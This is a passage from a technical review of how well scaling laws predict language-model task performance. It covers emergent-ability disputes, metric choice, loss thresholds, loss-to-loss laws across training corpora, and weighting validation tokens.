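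| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Most of the improvement in single tokens happens before the exact-match score rises much. As models grow from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the average number of correct tokens per answer rises from two to nearly seven, but the score stays below 2%. The next three increases in model size add fewer than three correct tokens per answer and raise the score to 61%.

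The size of the test also matters. The model with 100 million parameters gives about one fully correct answer in 3,000 questions, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked both effects on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers with token edit distance instead of exact matching, the jumps became smooth improvements. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens needed to reach the correct answer. They also generated more test questions, on which even the smallest model scored above chance under exact matching.

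"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked for jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. To flag possible jumps, it divided the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical size of a step from one model to the next. Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 4, while scores of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 40 give about 25. At most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. In a separate list of emergent cases labelled by hand, over 92% used either exact matching or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This suggests that the choice of metric may explain many of the jumps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because these are also two of the most common metrics in BIG-Bench.

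Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo ran a more direct test on LaMDA, a Google model family. They rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's grade had jumped, using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the sum, over all options, of the squared difference between the probability the model gives an option and that option's true value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

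Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they noted that several of their examples were classification tasks, which have no long answer in which small errors could build up. They also could not use the smooth loss to predict the model size at which the score would start to rise.

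### Where multiple-choice scores lose their link to compute

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined how a smooth quantity becomes an irregular multiple-choice score. They tested five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the steps of the calculation:

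log-probability of the right answer → its probability → its share among the listed options → accuracy or Brier score

At each step they measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was a log-probability. Converting log-probability to probability left the rank correlation unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the proportion of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

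The drop occurs when the wrong answers enter the calculation. Consider one question with four options and three models of increasing size:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.008, 0.004, 0.002 | 0.030, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.032, 0.005, 0.003 |
| Share of the right answer | 42% | 33% | 50% |
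| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Mark | correct | wrong | correct |

The probability of the right answer doubles each time, as a scaling law might predict. But the medium model also raises the probability of one wrong answer, by more, so it gets the question wrong. The Brier score also gets worse and then better, even though it is continuous. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute grows. For any given probability of the right answer, however, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends.

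They also argue that these fluctuations do not cancel when averaged over a benchmark, because a small shift towards one wrong option can lose a whole mark while the same shift towards another leaves the score unchanged. The forecasts in the previous section suggest that much of the fluctuation does cancel, since several came within two or three points of the measured accuracy. Shifts would not cancel if they affected many questions in the same way, for example if larger models came to favour a common misconception.

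The INCITE model family was a slight outlier in these results, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspect that benchmark questions had leaked into its training text.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Du and colleagues found jumps that neither of these accounts fully explains. On eight of their twelve tasks, including HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. The other four tasks were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation. On these, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained separately, on at most 500 billion tokens each, never got clearly above chance on any of the four.

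They repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and began to rise at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but before that threshold it was no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores on a four-option question by giving each option 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). A model can lower its Brier score by spreading probability more evenly across the options, so a smooth Brier curve does not prove that it has begun to learn the task.

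Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher pretraining loss and present in models with a lower one. A scaling law for the loss converts this threshold loss into a threshold in size or compute. A model reaches a threshold loss η when the part of its loss above the floor E has shrunk to η − E. In the corrected Chinchilla law, this part falls as compute to the power −0.178, so the compute needed grows as (η − E)^(−5.6). If one estimate of the floor puts the threshold 0.3 above it and another puts it 0.2 above, with the rest of the law unchanged, the second implies about ten times as much compute. A forecaster who knew the threshold loss could therefore still badly misjudge when a model would reach it.

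The threshold of 2.2 applies only to one mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenized in one way. Du and colleagues have no firm explanation for why four such different tasks share a threshold, though they suspect that these tasks differ from others in difficulty. RACE has a similar question format but had no threshold.

The question format may still have some effect, since Bhagia's small models improved steadily on MMLU in one format and stayed at chance in the other. The GSM8K result is also less certain than the exam results, because Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match.

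### Six kinds of curve

These disputes concern sudden rises, but scores can be unpredictable in other ways. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy against loss for the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had run on their models, and sorted the curves into six classes. Only 18 (39%) were predictable. The examples below come from several sets of models.

| Class | What the score does as the loss falls | Example |
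|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little scatter | HellaSwag, in the runs by Du and colleagues |
| Inverse | Falls | NeQA, questions with an added "not" |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA, in the runs by Gadre and colleagues |
| Noisy | Rises, but with wide scatter | MMLU, much more in some sets of models than in others |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | BoolQ, over a narrow range of loss |
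| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Arithmetic in GPT-3 |

On some tasks, scores fall as models get better at predicting text, a pattern called inverse scaling. One example is NeQA, a set of negated multiple-choice questions from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest to find such tasks. A model that overlooks the "not" picks the answer to the original question, so the more original questions it can answer, the more negated ones it gets wrong. Later work cited by Lourie, Hu and Cho found that scores on some of these tasks recover in still larger models, making the curve U-shaped.

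The same task can fall into different classes in different experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's models with DataDecide, a public collection of models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on the ten tasks both had used. They measured every model's loss on the same C4 text. CommonsenseQA accuracy rose and fell in Gadre's models but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options, and the two projects also differed in model design and how they presented questions. BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide because those models covered too small a range of loss, but a trend appeared over the wider range of Gadre's models. Measuring the loss on different held-out text can also reverse which training corpus looks better.

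Mistakes in a test can also produce odd curves. Lourie, Hu and Cho left Social IQa out of their analysis because one version of the testing software listed the wrong answers as correct, and Gadre and colleagues used that version for at least some of their experiments.

The 39% could change with stricter definitions or larger models. Lourie, Hu and Cho defined the classes informally and sorted the curves by eye. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some flat curves may belong to tasks that were too hard for models of that size. Still, their result shows that irregular curves are common among well-known tasks, so a developer needs to check that a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

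### Why a break is invisible from below

A scaling law can be extended only if one formula holds along the whole curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho call a point where the formula stops holding a structural break. A developer whose largest model is below such a point has no data beyond it.

The difficulty remains even if the true curve is a smooth S-shape. Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test starts at 25% and ends at 85%, and that with x standing for the number of tenfold increases in compute past the midpoint, it follows

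accuracy = 25 + 60 / (1 + e^(−4x))

The model scores 25.02% two tenfold increases before the midpoint, 26.1% one before, 55% at the midpoint and 84% one tenfold increase after it. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 25% up or down by about 1.4 points, so a developer who stops one tenfold increase short of the midpoint can't distinguish the model's scores from random guessing. The same measurements would fit a task on which the score takes off five tenfold increases later, or never. Results on Word in Context looked like this when GPT-3's developers attributed the failure to the kind of model they had built.

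The developer can make a better prediction if some other measurement is already changing. In the ten-token example, the loss per token halves with each larger model. Anyone who measured it in the first three models could predict that the fourth would score 13.5%, even though the first three scored 0%, 0% and 2%. Below the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found, accuracy and the probability of the right option are both flat, so neither can be used to predict the rise.

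### Averages, smoother losses and better technique

There are three main replies to this pessimism. One is to forecast an average over many tasks, as Gadre and colleagues did. Averaging smooths out sudden jumps as well as noise. If 100 tasks each jump from failure to success at a different model size, the average climbs smoothly, one point at a time. But the average doesn't show which task will jump next, which someone worried about a particular dangerous ability would want to know. Gadre's 17 tasks also exclude any on which scores rise only in larger models.

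Another reply is to forecast the downstream loss instead of accuracy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this loss improved smoothly in their models, without emergence. They predicted it for models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest of their small runs. Depending on the method, the forecasts were off by 1% to 2% on HellaSwag and by 10% to 18% on ARC-Easy, an easier set of school science questions.

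In these experiments, the downstream loss typically fell faster, relative to the training loss, as the training loss approached its floor. Suppose the gap between the downstream loss and its floor equals the square root of the gap between the training loss and its floor. Cutting the training gap from 0.4 to 0.3 then lowers the downstream loss by 0.08, and cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.13. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the relevant text is rare in the training data, so models fit it only when they are larger or have trained for longer. If so, a mild form of emergence appears even in the loss, but as a curve that a formula can describe.

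A smooth downstream loss only partly solves the problem because it leaves out the wrong answers. Bhagia's attempt to include them increased the forecast errors.

Finally, better techniques may make task scores easier to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice, and they compare forecasting to training neural networks, which was notoriously hard until researchers learned how to design, initialise and optimise them. Some of the irregular curves do look fixable. BoolQ needed a wider range of models, and using more questions reduces noise. The direct law of Krajewski and colleagues also worked on all twelve of its benchmarks, though only over a short extrapolation.

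### Which irregularities survive a change of metric

Jumps that come from exact matching on long answers mostly disappear when researchers give credit for each token. Inverse scaling on a task like NeQA is harder to remove, because the model actually comes to prefer the wrong option as it grows, and any metric that compares the options will show this. The downstream loss could hide it, since the probability of the right answer may rise while that of the wrong answer rises faster. Curves that change class with the number of options or the prompt style depend on the whole test, so changing only the metric may not fix them.

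Some sudden changes also persist in continuous measurements. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained copies of small models to do addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. It then tested them on numbers of a different length from those in training. The results fell into separate clusters, with some copies succeeding and others failing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which varies continuously with the token losses. For an ability like this, a forecast from a few small runs may fail because two runs of the same size can end up in different clusters.

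*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary, but small models trained on narrow data may not behave like large ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that combining easy and hard questions in one score can create an apparent threshold even if performance on each group improves smoothly.

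According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. They still can't reliably tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

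## Why models with equal loss differ when their training text differs

Even when a task's score rises smoothly as the loss falls, a curve fitted to models trained on one kind of text often does not fit models trained on another.

One reason is that the average loss hides differences between subjects. Suppose that a validation corpus (the held-out text on which researchers measure the loss) is 90% everyday writing and 10% science. Model A has a loss of 2.40 on the everyday writing and 3.00 on the science. Model B, which was trained on more science, has losses of 2.48 and 2.28. Both average 2.46, but B typically assigns the correct token in scientific text about twice the probability that A does, so B will probably do better on a science exam.

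### A law from one loss to another

A loss-to-loss law is a fitted curve that predicts the loss on one kind of text or task from the loss on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a shifted power law fits most pairs:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the known loss and L_y is the one to predict. E_x and E_y are their floors, the losses that would remain after unlimited training. The law relates the gaps L_x − E_x and L_y − E_y. K is the gap on y when the gap on x is 1, and the exponent κ (kappa) sets how the curve bends.

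This shape follows from the scaling laws for compute. If the gap on x shrinks as a·C^(−s) and the gap on y as b·C^(−t), then eliminating the compute C gives

L_y − E_y = b · ((L_x − E_x)/a)^(t/s)

So κ is t/s, the ratio of the two rates of improvement, and K is b/a^κ. If κ is 1, plotting one loss against the other gives a straight line. If κ is below 1, each further 0.01 drop in the known loss lowers the other loss by more as the known loss nears its floor. If κ is above 1, each drop lowers the other loss by less as the floor nears.

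The floor E_y depends on both the training text and the text being predicted. A model trained only on English prose would predict code poorly even after unlimited training, so its floor on code is higher than that of a model trained on code.

### Six corpora compared

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora. FineWeb is a filtered collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is the part that a filter rated as educational. SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus are broad mixtures, Proof Pile 2 is mostly mathematical text, and StarCoder is entirely code. The researchers tested the fitted curves on the 3.3-billion-parameter models described earlier, one for each corpus.

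They fitted the shifted power law to three relations:

| Relation | Known loss | Loss to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | A model trained on corpus A, measured on A | A model of the same size, trained on as many tokens of corpus B, measured on B |
| Train-to-test | A model trained on corpus A, measured on A | The same model, measured on other text or on a task |
| Test-to-test | A model trained on corpus A, measured on a task | A model of the same size, trained on as many tokens of corpus B, measured on the same task |

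In the train-to-train relation, κ stayed between 0.88 and 1.13 for every pair of corpora, so the losses fell at similar rates. K ranged more widely, from 0.55 to 1.72. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, the fitted values are K = 0.63 and κ = 1.10, with floors of 1.97 and 0.85 respectively. A model with a loss of 2.47 on FineWeb-Edu is 0.50 above its floor. If the developer had trained the same model on StarCoder instead, its predicted loss on code would be 0.63 × 0.50^1.10 + 0.85, or about 1.14.

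### The best model size for any corpus

The train-to-train law implies that the compute-optimal model size is the same for every corpus. When two models of the same size are trained on the same number of tokens, one from corpus A and one from corpus B, the loss on B always rises and falls with the loss on A. The size that gives the lowest loss on A for a given amount of compute therefore also gives the lowest loss on B.

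Hoffmann's formula can't express this exactly. Raising the sum of its two penalties to the power κ does not give another sum of the same form unless κ is 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used Kaplan's way of joining the terms, with a floor added:

L(N, D) = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

Here, raising the bracket to a further power only changes the constants. With this formula, the best size grew as compute to a power between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six corpora. With Hoffmann's formula, the exponent was 0.50 on the four general corpora, 0.46 on Proof Pile 2 and 0.45 on StarCoder. Hoffmann and colleagues had found a slightly higher exponent for code than for web text, so the differences between corpora have no consistent direction. The best size is probably similar for most corpora, but how exactly the rule holds depends partly on the formula.

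### From training loss to a task

The train-to-test curves bend very differently for different tasks. The table uses the published constants for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. According to the fitted scaling law, the best of the 88 smaller runs is near the second row, and the 3.3-billion-parameter model is near the third.

| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Gap above its floor | HellaSwag loss (κ = 1.08) | Loss on science and mathematics in MMLU (κ = 0.53) | ARC-Easy loss (κ = 0.36) |
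|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 1.00 | 3.05 | 3.76 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 0.50 | 2.56 | 3.04 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 0.25 | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.91 |
| 1.97 | 0 | 2.12 | 1.41 | 0.07 |

HellaSwag loss falls almost one for one with the training loss. ARC-Easy loss falls by about 0.02 for each 0.01 of training loss between the first two rows, and by about 0.03 between the next two. ARC-Easy loss is predicted to fall from 4.75 to a floor of 0.07, but more than half of that improvement lies beyond the largest model trained in the experiment. The floor is therefore a guess from a long extrapolation, and it would mean that the model typically gives each correct token a probability of 93%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that badly estimated floors are usually the cause when their forecasts fail.

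By contrast, as models get better at English, each further improvement helps less with code. For models trained on corpora with little or no code, such as FineWeb, κ was above 1 for loss on StarCoder. If κ were 2, for example, cutting the FineWeb gap from 0.50 to 0.25 would lower the code loss by 0.19 K, but closing the remaining 0.25 would lower it by only another 0.06 K. The fitted floors were also well above those of models trained on code, so more compute would not make up for the missing text. This was true even of mixtures that look alike, such as SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus.

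The test-to-test relation gives a task's loss floor for each training corpus. The HellaSwag floor was between 2.08 and 2.12 for the four general corpora, 2.39 for Proof Pile 2 and 2.48 for StarCoder. In the relation from FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, the constants are K = 1.64 and κ = 0.74, so if a model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a HellaSwag loss of 2.56, a matched model trained on StarCoder should have a loss of about 3.37.

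### Forecasts for a new corpus

A developer with a scaling law for one corpus can use these relations to fit one for another corpus with less compute. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by fitting the train-to-train curve to only eight small runs on the new corpus and using it to translate the old law. The translated law explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation in loss across all 88 runs on the new corpus, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. Laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%.

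Forecasts of the 3.3-billion-parameter models' task loss improved much less. The table gives the average relative error over five new corpora. The researchers had eight small runs on each new corpus, and the two loss-to-loss methods also used a 3.3-billion-parameter run on FineWeb-Edu.

| Method | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU, humanities | MMLU, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the same task loss as on FineWeb-Edu | 9.2% | 24.8% | 11.0% | 11.5% |
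| Extend the trend of task loss against compute on the new corpus | 1.7% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Predict from the training loss on FineWeb-Edu | 1.6% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Predict from the task loss on FineWeb-Edu | 1.2% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 6.4% |

Ignoring the change of corpus caused errors of 9% to 25%, so the origin of the text matters. But once a developer has eight runs on the new corpus, extending their trend works nearly as well as the best loss-to-loss method. Predicting from the task loss did badly on the humanities questions, probably because that loss is noisy and the noise affects both sides of the fit.

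Brandfonbrener and colleagues also plotted the error rate on each task against the downstream loss, and models from all six corpora fell roughly on one curve per task. When they plotted the error rate against the pretraining loss, each corpus had its own curve. This suggests that the origin of the training text mostly affects how pretraining loss relates to downstream loss, and has little effect on how downstream loss relates to accuracy.

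### Changing one thing at a time

All these models shared one architecture, one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and one training recipe, so we can't tell from them whether other choices would move the curves as much as the data did. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied each choice in turn. They borrowed the approach from research on image classifiers, where most changes to a model didn't alter the relationship between its accuracy on one set of images and its accuracy on another. The main exception was training on more diverse images.

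The researchers trained Llama and Mamba models on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and Pile UC, a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. Llama is a transformer, which compares each token with earlier ones. Mamba is a state-space model, which instead carries a running summary of the text forward. The models had up to about 420 million parameters and were trained on up to 8.4 billion tokens. The study also included public models with up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of over 6,000 checkpoints, the saved states of models during training.

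For each setup, the researchers plotted the loss on other text and on ten tasks against the loss on FineWeb-Edu. Then they changed one factor and trained new models from scratch. If the new checkpoints fell on the old curve, that factor did not affect the relationship between the losses, although it could still change the compute needed to reach a given point on the curve.

To measure how far a curve had moved, they calculated the area between the old and new curves from 0 to 2 bits per byte. Dividing the area by 2 gives the average distance between the curves.

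| Factor changed | Area between the curves | Average distance, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Architecture | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Model size | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Context length (how much text the model sees at once) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Changing the training text moved the curve about ten times as far as any other change. But public models trained on the Pile and on a deduplicated version of it fell on the same curve, probably because removing duplicates left the mix of subjects mostly unchanged.

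The first version of the paper, which measured loss per token rather than per byte, also named the tokenizer as a major factor. Suppose a model needs 60 bits to predict a 100-byte passage. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 25 tokens, the loss is 2.4 bits per token. If another splits it into 20, the loss is 3.0 bits per token, although the model predicted the passage equally well. The loss per byte is 0.6 bits in both cases. After switching to loss per byte, Mayilvahanan and colleagues listed the tokenizer among the factors with limited impact.

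### Three models with similar losses

The study directly compares Llama models with 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The first column of numbers is the average loss over five kinds of held-out web text and mixtures, and the other columns are losses on the correct answers of a task.

| Trained on | Average validation loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
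| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| Pile UC | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 on MMLU and the C4 model has a loss of 5.33. The FineWeb-Edu model therefore gives the correct tokens on MMLU a typical probability of about 11%, compared with about 0.5% for the C4 model. The model trained on Pile UC has the lowest validation loss of the three but does worst on HellaSwag and PIQA. The C4 model does slightly better than the FineWeb-Edu model on those two common-sense tests, while the FineWeb-Edu model does best on the school and exam questions.

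MMLU loss changes very quickly at this scale, so the MMLU numbers should be read with some care. A slightly smaller Llama, with 365 million parameters, had an MMLU loss of 3.52 after training on FineWeb-Edu, although its loss on FineWeb-Edu was only 0.08 higher than the larger model's. The order of the three corpora was the same at both sizes. The MMLU numbers are also losses, not scores. On ARC-Challenge and another science test, the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance, even though their loss on the correct answers followed the power law.

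Architecture mattered much less on average. The Mamba model trained on C4 had an average task loss of 4.75, compared with 4.78 for the matching Llama model. For Pile UC, the losses were 4.70 for Mamba and 4.68 for Llama. Differences on individual tasks could be larger. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but their ARC-Easy losses were 5.27 and 5.73. That gap of 0.46 is almost as large as the gap between the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4. The claim that only data matters therefore describes averages well but is less reliable for any single task.

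### The perplexity-capability correspondence

These results fit the rule that models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have similar abilities. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence.

The example of models A and B suggests why the training text has to be the same for equal loss to mean similar skills. If two models train on the same mixture and reach an average loss of 2.46, both have probably reached about 2.40 on everyday writing and 3.00 on science, since they saw these in the same proportions. The average loss is then enough to indicate a model's skills. A model trained on more science has a different set of skills at the same average loss.

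Lourie and colleagues compared loss with scores on six multiple-choice tasks for models with 4 to 268 million parameters, including some with randomly chosen shapes, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. On each task, the models fell along a common, sometimes noisy, curve of score against loss. Models with pre-norm and post-norm designs also shared a curve. Two models with the same loss should therefore have similar scores, but this doesn't make the scores predictable, because some of the curves were irregular or did not rise steadily.

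That is enough for choosing between architectures, because the design that needs less compute to reach any given loss also needs less to reach any given ability. It doesn't help a developer choose between corpora, and Lourie and colleagues say small experiments have limited power to settle such choices.

The earlier experiments in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) seem to contradict the correspondence. The models were trained on artificial text, some of it generated by simple grammars and some by another language model. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones did better on downstream tasks by 2.0% to 6.9%, depending on the text. A lookup table that stores the right probabilities for every context has a perfect loss, but it did worse on one task than every normally trained transformer.

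These experiments measured ability by fitting a simple linear classifier to the models' internal representations, whereas the later studies tested the models' own answers. A lookup table is an extreme case because it has no useful internal representation. The results still show that equal loss on the same text does not guarantee equal ability, even though the two usually go together in models trained in similar ways.

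Models can follow the same curve from validation loss to task results even when their training text is worded differently. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of up to 600 million parameters on text from one corpus, Dolma 3. Some models were given only fresh text, some the same text several times, and some paraphrases written by a small language model. All of them fell on one curve. The paraphrases differed in author and style but came from the same documents, which suggests that subject matter affects the curve more than exact wording does.

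### How the choice of validation text reverses a ranking

To compare models trained on different corpora, researchers have to measure the models' losses on the same text. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed how much the choice of that text matters, using the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 and RedPajama. They plotted the models' task scores against their loss on C4, and then against their loss on code in 100 programming languages.

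On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama fell on the same curve when the researchers plotted scores against loss on C4. When they plotted scores against loss on code, the C4 models seemed far better, scoring higher even with a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4 but worse when they measured it on code.

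The effect probably arises because RedPajama contains a lot of code, while C4 is made of web pages. In the invented numbers below, models trained on either corpus have the same HellaSwag scores and the same losses on C4, but those trained on RedPajama predict code better.

| Compute | HellaSwag score, either corpus | Loss on C4, either corpus | Loss on code, trained on C4 | Loss on code, trained on RedPajama |
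|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 50% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| High | 60% | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama lie on the same curve when their HellaSwag scores are plotted against loss on C4. The two corpora are equally good for HellaSwag, but RedPajama also teaches code, so a model trained on it has a lower loss on code than its HellaSwag score would predict. Plotting the scores against loss on code therefore makes C4 look much more efficient at teaching common sense. The model trained on C4 scores 60% at a loss of 2.8, while the model trained on RedPajama scores only 40% at a loss of 2.6.

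Every validation corpus contains some mix of subjects and favours models trained on a similar mix. Comparing training corpora by how well models trained with equal compute perform on the tasks of interest avoids this problem, but requires training models on each one. Loss figures from two AI companies are hard to compare for the same reason, since their training data differs and their validation text usually does too.

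### Weighting the tokens that matter

One proposed fix is to give some tokens more weight than others when averaging the loss. In the example with models A and B, both had an average loss of 2.46 over all tokens. Over the scientific tokens alone, the average would be 3.00 for A and 2.28 for B, which correctly ranks B above A for a science exam.

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) used a program to find such weights for each task. They first confirmed the problem by training two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. After the same amount of compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

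Their method gives every token i in a fixed validation text a weight w_i and computes a capability score for each model:

S = −(1/n) · Σ w_i · log p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to token i, and n is the number of characters in the text. If every weight were 1, S would be the ordinary loss per character. An S-shaped curve that starts at the score from random guessing converts S into a predicted accuracy.

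The weights come from a small language model with 1.8 billion parameters, which reads the validation text and outputs a number for each token. The researchers left this model unchanged and trained only one added layer. To compare models with different tokenizers, they first spread each token's loss evenly over its characters. They then alternated between fitting the S-shaped curve to the known task scores of many models, with the weights fixed, and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error, with the curve fixed.

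The validation text had only 550 examples, mostly from the benchmarks themselves. Ge and colleagues fitted the weights to the smaller models in several open families and tested the forecasts on larger models. The table converts their published mean squared errors into typical errors in points of accuracy.

| Task | Weighted tokens | All tokens counted equally | Loss on the correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
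| MMLU | 3.8 | 15 | 18 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24 | 29 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27 | 31 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16 | 19 |
| CMMLU (a Chinese exam) | 5.8 | 16 | 19 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18 |

The weights reduced the error by a factor of about three to five on every task except HellaSwag, where the plain average did slightly better. HellaSwag asks the model to continue a description of an ordinary scene, which is close to what the average loss measures. On a BBH puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the method put high weights on tokens that a model can predict only by keeping track of who holds which ball.

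In a further test on the two series trained on different mixtures, typical errors were around one point. This was easier than forecasting for an entirely new mixture, because the researchers had included early checkpoints from both series when they fitted the weights. The method also needs task scores from dozens of models to fit those weights. The added layer probably has many more parameters than there were models to fit, so the weights might not work for very different models. Ge and colleagues report that the results depend on the choice of validation text, and that more varied text worked better.

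The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models with the same loss on the correct answers had about the same accuracy whatever their training corpus, but here that loss was the worst predictor. The models here differed much more than those in the earlier study. They came from several companies, with different architectures, tokenizers and data, and about half had gone through post-training. Ge and colleagues attribute the result to biases in the pretraining data, which can make some answer wordings more probable without making the model more accurate. The correct-answer loss may be a dependable measure only among models that differ only in their training corpus.

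Chen's method, which predicts a separate loss for each subject, addresses the same problem more coarsely but can be fitted with fewer fully trained models.

### Larger models, other tasks and post-training

The main experiments used small models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, and the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained were about an eighth of that size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also included public models of up to 20 billion parameters, but many of these had too few checkpoints to fit a curve. They think it unlikely that larger models would behave differently, but the uncertainty about the floors is some reason for caution.

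Nearly all the tasks were multiple-choice questions, which have a natural smooth measure, the loss on the correct answer. Tasks such as writing a program or a long proof lack one, because many answers are acceptable and a low probability for one of them may not mean much.

Like the forecasts in earlier sections, these laws leave out post-training. In the scores that Ge and colleagues collected, post-training raised Qwen2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 73.8% to 87.3% and lowered Yi 6B's accuracy on BBH from 44.8% to 31.0%. These changes are as large as many of the differences between corpora.

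Some unusual training methods may also change the relation between loss and accuracy, even when the training text stays the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw signs that weight tying might do so. In weight tying, a model saves parameters by using the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Saunshi and colleagues on gradual stacking, in which developers start with a shallow network and add layers during training, copying the new layers' starting values from partly trained ones. Models trained this way had a different relation between perplexity and accuracy than normally trained models. If that result holds at larger scale, a company could improve a model's reasoning by changing how it trains the model, and the pretraining loss would not show the gain.

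## Which sources of text help which tasks

Training text changes the relation between loss and ability, but developers also need to know which text to collect. To find out, some researchers train matched models that differ only in their training text, so any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the text. Others look for patterns across public models. This takes much less compute, but public models also differ in size, design and date, any of which could produce the same pattern.

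### Removing one source at a time

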